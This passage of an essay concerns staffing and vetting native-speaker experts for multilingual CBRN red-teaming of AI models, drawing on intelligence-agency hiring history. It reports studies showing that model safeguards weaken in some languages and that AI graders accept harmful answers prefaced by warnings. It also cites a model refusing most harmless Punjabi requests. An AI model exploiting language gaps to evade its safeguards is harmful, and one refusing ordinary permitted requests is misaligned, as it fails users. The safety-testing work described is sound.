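Governments have hired people like Shirin for secret work for decades. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI urgently needed speakers of Arabic, Persian, Pashto and other languages, but struggled to hire them. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2009 that the bureau had met its hiring targets in only two of 14 critical languages, and that bringing in a contract linguist took about 19 months.

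The FBI also watched some of them more closely after it hired them. The New York Times reported in 2015 that hundreds of employees were in a program called Post-Adjudication Risk Management, which the bureau had created to keep foreign spies from coercing new linguists. These employees had more security interviews and polygraph tests than their colleagues, and the bureau paid closer attention to their travel, their messages and the files they downloaded. Some complained that the program limited their assignments and stalled their careers. Employees knew they were in it but not exactly why, and seemed to have no way to appeal.

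A decent argument for such a program is that extra monitoring can let an employer hire someone it would otherwise reject, and a linguist may prefer a job with more interviews to no job. But the FBI doesn't seem to have published how many spies the program caught or deterred, so outsiders can't tell whether it was worth the resentment it caused. An AI company that copies the program should tell each tester the reason for the extra checks and when they will end or be reviewed, such as after a year. It should also base the checks on access, since a linguist with relatives abroad doesn't need them if the job involves nothing hazardous.

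### The army's immigrant recruits

A more ambitious US military program, Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI), began enlisting immigrants without green cards in 2009 if they had medical training or spoke a language the military needed. In return, they could become citizens quickly. More than 10,000 people joined.

In September 2016 the Pentagon tightened the checks, requiring every recruit, even one who would drive a truck, to undergo the kind of investigation normally used for a top-secret clearance, plus a counterintelligence review. Investigators couldn't keep up. About 1,800 recruits were still waiting for basic training, and about 1,000 of them had lost their legal immigration status during the wait, according to a Pentagon memo that The Washington Post reported on in 2017. The delay may itself have created a security risk, because someone who fears deportation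 is easier to pressure.

The Associated Press later found that the Army had discharged 502 of these recruits in the year to July 2018. Some told its reporters that the Army had called them security risks because they had relatives abroad, as almost all immigrants do. Recruits sued over blocked citizenship applications and unexplained discharges, and one of them, a Brazilian reservist, then got his place back. In January 2019 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that the Pentagon had violated the constitutional rights of naturalized MAVNI soldiers by subjecting them to repeated security checks that other soldiers didn't face, without suspecting them individually of anything.

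The Pentagon had reason to worry. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student, joined the Army Reserve through the program in 2016 while working for Chinese intelligence, for which he had collected information on engineers and scientists. On his background form, he denied any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received an eight-year sentence.

If Ji was the only foreign agent in MAVNI, banning its recruits by nationality would have excluded about 10,000 people to stop one. Others may have gone uncaught, but even ten would be only 0.1% of the recruits. AI companies can learn more from the queue for checks. The Pentagon based the depth of each check on where recruits came from instead of what they would have access to, so scarce investigators spent their time on people who posed little danger.

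### Interpreters in Iraq and Afghanistan

In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military relied heavily on interpreters employed by contractors, including about 9,000 in Iraq alone in early 2009. It vetted them according to the access their work required. Interpreters who went on patrol could be local people without a security clearance, while those who worked with secret intelligence had to be US citizens with one. This graded vetting let the military use thousands of people whom it could never have cleared.

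The most damaging known leak came from the cleared group. Mariam Thompson, an American citizen born in Lebanon, was a contract linguist with a top-secret clearance at a base in Iraq. In 2017 she met a Lebanese man with connections to the armed group Hezbollah over video chat, through a relative, and fell in love with him. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the man asked her who had helped the Americans, and she gave him the identities of at least eight informants. In 2021 a court sentenced her to 23 years in prison.

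A ban on foreign nationals would not have stopped Thompson, because she was a citizen. A perfect check when she was hired would not have stopped her either, because she met the man years later. Investigators found her through computer logs, which showed that she had suddenly begun opening files on informants that she didn't need for her job. An earlier conversation about the relationship might have prevented the harm, but only if she had been willing to mention it.

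Linguists without foreign families have also leaked classified information. Reality Winner, who was born in Texas and learned Persian, Dari and Pashto in the Air Force, gave a secret report on Russian election hacking to a news site in 2017.

Suspicion of linguists has also hurt innocent people. In 2003 the Air Force charged Ahmad al-Halabi, a Syrian-born airman who translated at the Guantánamo Bay prison, with espionage and aiding the enemy. He spent about ten months in confinement. The Air Force dropped those charges in 2004, and he pleaded guilty to minor offences such as taking forbidden photographs.

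The shortage also led to bad translation. In 2019 and 2020, several recruiters for an American contractor pleaded guilty to a scheme to have other people take language tests for would-be interpreters. Some of those interpreters later served with combat units in Afghanistan. An AI company in a hurry to find a Persian-speaking chemist could be fooled in the same way, and would then have neither the security nor the expertise it was paying for.

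### Judging by passport or by conduct

Pressure on AI companies to hire fewer foreigners has grown since October 2026, when the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that prosecutors had not charged him with espionage. After the arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Officials had already suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

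There are some good arguments for such a restriction. Iran can threaten Shirin's mother however loyal Shirin is to her employer. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American investigators can't ring a police station in Isfahan to confirm that an applicant has a clean record, so they may know little about the first 25 years of her life. An earlier edition of Herbig's espionage study found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens and to have ties abroad. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's chip secrets, was a Chinese national.

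But many people have ties abroad and very few of them are spies, so even a real difference in risk is weak evidence about any one applicant. Threats to a spy or their family seem to have prompted only two of the 209 cases in Herbig's later study. That should be only mildly reassuring, because all 209 spies were Americans, and foreigners whose parents live in a police state may be easier to threaten. Google could also have caught Ding by his conduct, since he was copying files and running a Chinese company long before he resigned.

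A passport rule is also a poor defence against a careful infiltrator, who can choose which passport to show. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it expects people to keep applying for jobs "under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The North Korean KnowBe4 hired had claimed to be American.

A ban would cause a large loss of expertise. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. A ban would exclude a smaller share, because many of them have become citizens or permanent residents. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Some people would leave without being banned. In a 2023 survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent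 at American universities, 61% had thought about leaving the country, though those who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond.

Excluding fluent speakers like Shirin also weakens security when the tests are in other languages. Suppose a model gives 20 dangerous answers in Persian, of which Shirin would recognise 18 and a less fluent American chemist would recognise 12. Replacing her with the chemist leaves six more unreported. The company might then release the model with weaker safeguards in Persian, which any Persian speaker could exploit. The company has to weigh that risk against the small chance that Shirin leaks something.

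Judging conduct and contacts also has drawbacks. A proper review takes hours of a skilled investigator's time, and it relies on honest answers about things that no database records. Ji, for example, lied on his form and the Army let him in. A tester who passes the review can also come under pressure a year later.

A company can reduce those risks by asking everyone, including citizens, about their foreign contacts and what those contacts involve. A weekly call to a parent is ordinary, but unexplained money from abroad, a friend who keeps asking about work, or a relationship the tester has concealed deserves a closer look. Concealment is the strongest warning sign of the three, but only if honest people have no reason to hide their families. If having an Iranian mother is enough to disqualify an applicant, some loyal applicants will leave her off the form, and the reviewer will no longer be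 able to tell them from people like Ji.

For most testing, the better policy is to judge people by their conduct and contacts and to limit what each person can see. Nationality should decide the matter only where the law requires it, as it may when a CBRN test is likely to produce ITAR data. For the few jobs with the most dangerous access, a company could also reasonably refuse someone whose past it can't check at all, provided it applies the same standard to an American who spent ten years in the same place.

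Mulligan has proposed a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI staff. Citizenship would remove Shirin's licensing problem, since she would no longer be a foreign person under the EAR or ITAR. But the company would still need to ask about her mother in Isfahan.

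## Staffing tests when few experts speak the language

Shirin can't test a model in Persian by herself. Someone has to write the questions and play the attacker, and at least two people should grade the answers. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that each language needs people with both native fluency and deep knowledge of the hazard. For some languages, a company may find only a few dozen such people worldwide.

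### Do safeguards depend on the language?

Models often refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, those with little text for a model to learn from. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models still answered harmless requests in these languages, so they had not simply stopped following instructions. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports fewer safe answers in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, but ambiguous answers and refusals were unusually common in Odia and Kannada, so part of that gap may be confusion or excessive caution.

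*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes manual tests of whether Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, would help someone build a weapon at home. The developers tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and the model refused less often in Serbian, the low-resource language of the five. They judged it safe to release anyway, because even a version without refusals gave no information beyond what is on the web. The same gap in refusals would matter far more in a model that could provide more dangerous information.

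However, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of models from five companies in ten languages and found that 22, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, were least safe in English. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks, 389 of them about CBRN or explosive weapons. On tasks without local references, 12 of 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean. But red-teamers had refined the prompts against mostly American models, and translation may have made the prompts less effective. When the researchers asked for the same things directly, the five open-source models complied about six percentage points more often in Korean than in English, while the closed models complied less often in Korean.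 A company therefore can't assume, without testing, that its own model is weaker or stronger in another language.

Nearly all of this research measures whether models refuse, and newer versions of most of those models have since come out. No public results seem to address whether a leading model gives better weapons advice in Persian than in English. The Frontier Model Forum thinks English-only tests may understate what models can do, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. That is plausible, but only someone like Shirin could check it.

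The shortage of speakers also affects the research. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the grading in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but relied on Google Translate for other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) covers Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik partly because its authors could check the translations themselves. Safeguards may be weakest in the languages that nobody on a research team can read.

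### How government institutes staffed their joint tests

The best public examples of staffing come from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's joint test of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of agents, which had a separate cybersecurity strand.

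| | Chatbot test | Agent test (fraud and data leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Material | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks in each language |
| Human graders | Each institute graded one to three languages | The same |
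| Safety | Other languages within about 10 to 15% of English | English slightly better overall, but for only one of the two models |
| Disagreement between AI and human graders | Up to 18.9% (Japanese) and 15.0% (Telugu) | 15 to 41%, generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili |

The AI graders' most common mistake in the chatbot test was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. So the institutes still needed human graders, but for most languages they had few and did little cross-checking. In the agent test, Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grades for English. The report doesn't describe a similar check for any other language.

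The institutes used whichever speakers they had or could borrow. Australia's speakers came from Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Canada, which handled Cantonese, translated the prompts with Microsoft's software, but a native speaker had to make massive corrections because the software kept mixing up Cantonese and Mandarin.

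The Canadian team judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts useless. One asked for help infringing the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but that copyright has expired in Canada. A chemist who left Iran 15 years ago could make a more serious mistake of this kind by misjudging which materials someone there can buy today.

Neither the chatbot test nor the fraud and leaks strand covered CBRN weapons, so a fluent researcher from almost any field could help. A test of chemical weapons knowledge in Telugu would need a Telugu-speaking chemist.

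### From 40 experts to six

Suppose 40 people speak the language natively and know enough about chemical weapons to judge a model's answers. If 60% of them pass vetting, 24 remain. If a quarter of those agree to do the work, the company has six testers. Each works four hours a day for 20 days, so they supply 480 of the 600 hours the test needs.

| | Testers | Hours in 20 days | Days needed for 600 hours |
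|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6 | 480 | 25 |
| One tester leaves | 5 | 400 | 30 |
| Only 30% pass vetting | 3 | 240 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but a 30% pass rate is plausible if the company rejects anyone with a relative abroad. The situation could also be worse than the table shows, because a rival laboratory may already have hired two of the six.

The company has more control over how many people agree. If a third of the 24 agreed instead of a quarter, eight testers would supply 640 hours, which is enough. Better pay, hours that fit around a university job and a promise to keep names private could persuade two more people to agree. Letting more people through vetting could also fill the gap, but might mean accepting more risk.

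### Which protections a manager will want to cut

Suppose the 600 hours consist of 240 hours of attack planning and 120 hours each of question writing, grading and independent second grading. A manager who has only 480 hours will be tempted to make up the missing 120 by reducing the testers' protections.

The simplest change is to raise the daily limit from four hours to five, which gives exactly 600 hours. If one tester then leaves, the others would each have to work six hours a day. The manager could instead fit the test into 480 hours by dropping the second grading, but that would remove the protection against false scores.

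Rotating testers between disturbing and ordinary work is also hard to keep up. If each tester plans attacks on only two days out of five, the six of them can do 192 hours of that work, not 240. There is little evidence for any particular limit, but people testing in their first language may need a limit more than most, because a realistic scenario in Persian, for example, may be set in a city where the tester's parents live.

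A small team also makes it harder for testers to use their right to refuse. If one of six testers declines all attack planning, each of the other five has to do 48 hours of it instead of 40. The tester knows exactly who will do the extra work and may carry on out of loyalty, whereas in a team of 100 the extra work would be spread too thinly for anyone to notice.

A company should therefore set the protections before it decides how large the test will be. With 480 hours, it could run 80% of the planned test and keep the second grading. Attack planning would fall to 192 hours, the most the two-day limit allows. The results would be less complete, but that is better than running the full test and getting unreliable scores from exhausted people. The company should report which scenarios it left out.

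### When everyone knows everyone

An anonymous survey of six people can still reveal individual answers. Suppose their average score on a distress questionnaire is 12. One person leaves, and the average for the remaining five is 10. If nobody else's score has changed, the manager can work out that the person who left scored 22. An outside organisation could collect the answers and publish results only for groups of at least ten, combining several languages. It would also need a way to warn the company about trouble in one team without revealing who reported it.

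Complaints are even easier to trace. If someone reports that a manager ignored a dangerous answer in Persian, the manager knows that one of six people wrote the complaint, so removing the name does little to protect whoever wrote it. The company could instead protect the whole team, for example by having an outsider review any decision to drop a team member in the six months after a complaint.

Published results can also identify testers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language and showing how far graders disagreed, which is good scientific practice. But when only a few people could have done the work, naming the language and specialism may identify them almost as clearly as printing their names. A company could give the detailed results to a government institute and publish only figures that combine several languages.

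*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes how a decade of workshops on Arabic language technology produced a group of researchers who know one another, work together across institutions and share datasets informally. This has been good for the field, but in a hazardous evaluation, sharing a dataset with an old friend would be a leak. The second person to grade an answer may be a former student of the first, and may hesitate to contradict her. If a company wants someone to check a sample of Shirin's Persian prompts for misuse, the only qualified reviewer may be a colleague who knows her family.

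These ties also have advantages. A friend may notice that a tester is struggling before any manager does, and can talk to her in her own language. The company can keep that benefit and still have someone without such ties make decisions about access and misconduct.

Having relatives abroad creates a more serious danger, though the only evidence of this comes from content moderators. In court documents filed in Kenya, moderators who covered Ethiopia described threats from the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group whose videos they had removed. One became afraid to visit his family after receiving a message that listed his and his colleagues' names and addresses. Reuters' *Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024) reports that, according to the moderators, their employer, Sama, first accused them of inventing the messages. It later agreed to investigate and moved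 one of them, whom the rebels had publicly identified, to a safehouse. Sama told Reuters that it was unable to comment.

Most testers are probably in less danger than these moderators were, because outsiders rarely know who graded a model's answers, whereas the rebels could see that their videos had disappeared. Interpreters in Iraq were in far more danger, and many wore masks on patrol so that militias wouldn't recognise them. But a hostile government could still threaten testers' parents if it learned the testers' names. An employer should agree in advance whom a tester can call about a threat at any hour, and who will pay if the tester has to move. It should also take a tester's first report seriously, because she is unlikely to make a second if her employer accuses her of lying.

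Counselling can be hard to find. A tester who speaks excellent English at work may still want to describe a nightmare in the language they had it in. There may be no therapist nearby who speaks that language, or the only one may go to the same mosque as the tester's aunt. An interpreter would be another person who hears the secrets and may know the family.

Zaghouani writes that stigma discourages people in Arab societies from seeking help for mental illness, and that Arabic-speaking societies differ substantially in how people express distress. A translated questionnaire with the usual cutoff might therefore miss someone who is unwell. The company could let each tester choose between a local therapist who works in English and a therapist in another city who speaks the tester's first language and works by video. Some will prefer English because nobody they know will hear about it.

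### More time or more people

The simplest remedy is a longer schedule. Six testers need 25 days instead of 20, and five need 30. But a company about to release a model won't want to wait a month for one language, and outside evaluators may have only days.

The testers don't need the new model to write their questions, though. If they write them before it is ready, 120 of the 600 hours move out of the busy period, and the remaining 480 fit into 20 days. Before the model arrives, they can also find out what someone could learn by searching the web in their language. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this because otherwise nobody can tell how much the model adds. A 20-day schedule has no slack if a tester leaves, so the company should allow 24 days, the time five testers would need.

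A company that retains testers all year can vet them before it urgently needs them, give them sick pay and get to know them. At $65 an hour for 20 hours a week, six testers for one language cost about $390,000 a year, roughly a fifth more than the top salary OpenAI advertised for one biosafety red-teamer. A large laboratory can afford that for a few languages, but 20 languages would cost $7.8 million a year, more than smaller evaluators can afford.

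Retained testers also need work between model tests. If the company fills that time with more attack planning, it will wear them out. They could instead spend part of the year on ordinary chemistry, preferably at a university, where they would also keep up with the terms chemists use.

Laboratories or governments could share testers as well as vetting, which might give a specialist in a rare language enough work to stay in the field. The Frontier Model Forum thinks government institutes are well placed to bring these experts together and provide secure systems. Governments have taken small steps towards sharing testers. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the two governments would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*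 (2026) does not list Iran as a member of the institutes' network, but the network has already tested models in Farsi because its institutes had fluent staff.

But sharing testers doesn't increase the hours available. If three laboratories each need 600 hours in the same month, they need 1,800 in total, but the pool has only 480. They would have to stagger their tests, although competitors tend to release models close together. One leak could also affect all three companies, and each might need its own export licence for the same person.

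### Splitting the expertise

If too few people know both the language and the chemistry, a company can pair a vetted chemist with a linguist. Only the chemist needs to see the whole attack plan. The linguist could translate passages in random order, with codes in place of the names of substances, so that she never has a complete set of instructions.

Having a linguist translate answers for a chemist works best when the text is not technical. An abbreviation used by Persian-speaking chemists may be what makes an answer dangerous, and a linguist might mistranslate it or not recognise it. The chemist reviewing the answer won't notice, because he sees only the translation. Hiding the names of substances makes such mistakes more likely. One of the six bilingual experts should therefore compare a sample of the translations with the originals.

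*ROK-FORTRESS* is the closest example of this division of labour. Red-team experts wrote new prompts, and native Korean speakers with degrees in subjects from law to linguistics translated them and adapted the local details. The translators then put the prompts back into English to check that the meaning had survived. They could opt in to sensitive content and had access to wellbeing resources. But they worked with complete prompts. Korean also has tens of millions of speakers, and South Korea has a large technology industry, so a team working in Tajik would have far fewer people to choose from.

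Machine translation reduces the number of people who see the material, as long as the company runs the software on its own servers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that hazardous material can also leak through unvetted translators and translation services. The company also shouldn't have the model under test translate its own answers, since a gap in the model's Persian could cause errors in both the answer and the translation.

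People still have to check the machine translations. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained little of the overall difference between languages, but that severe mistranslations caused some of the strangest results. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which compares ways to evaluate translations, estimates that one pass through 10,000 passages takes ordinary assessors about 1,700 hours and experts about 3,500. At those rates, checking 600 passages would take ordinary assessors about 100 hours and experts about 210. The company is short of only 120 hours, so checking could use up most or all of the time that machine translation saves, especially if the six experts have to do it.

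Some test material can't come from translation. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) argues that certain tests of Chinese safeguards depend on features of the writing system and on online slang, and need annotators who know the language and culture deeply. Machine translation is therefore better for sorting answers than for judging them. An English-speaking chemist can use it to set aside 400 obviously harmless answers, so that Shirin and her colleagues have time to read the other 200 in Persian. They should also read a few of the 400, in case the translation hid something harmful.

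AI graders could save more time, but their grades need to be checked against human grades in each language. Lee and colleagues tested groups of AI graders using a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The group that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 on them, but only 0.75 on prompts the researchers had adapted and translated into Korean. CBRN and explosives was also the hardest subject for AI graders. To measure such a drop in Persian, a company first needs Persian-speaking chemists to grade a sample.

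For most companies, the best plan is probably to retain a few experts in the languages that matter most, have them write questions early, and leave routine translation to linguists and software. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests full testing for a limited set of priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum standard for the rest. Even so, some languages will have no qualified tester when a model is ready.

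The company should then say that it hasn't tested the model for dangerous capabilities in that language, and could make the model more cautious there until it has. Extra caution makes the model less useful to ordinary users, who may already get worse service. In *IndicSafe*, one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. A student in Punjab could be refused help with her chemistry homework because the company failed to find a tester, so the company should set an end date for the extra caution and make someone responsible for hiring a tester.
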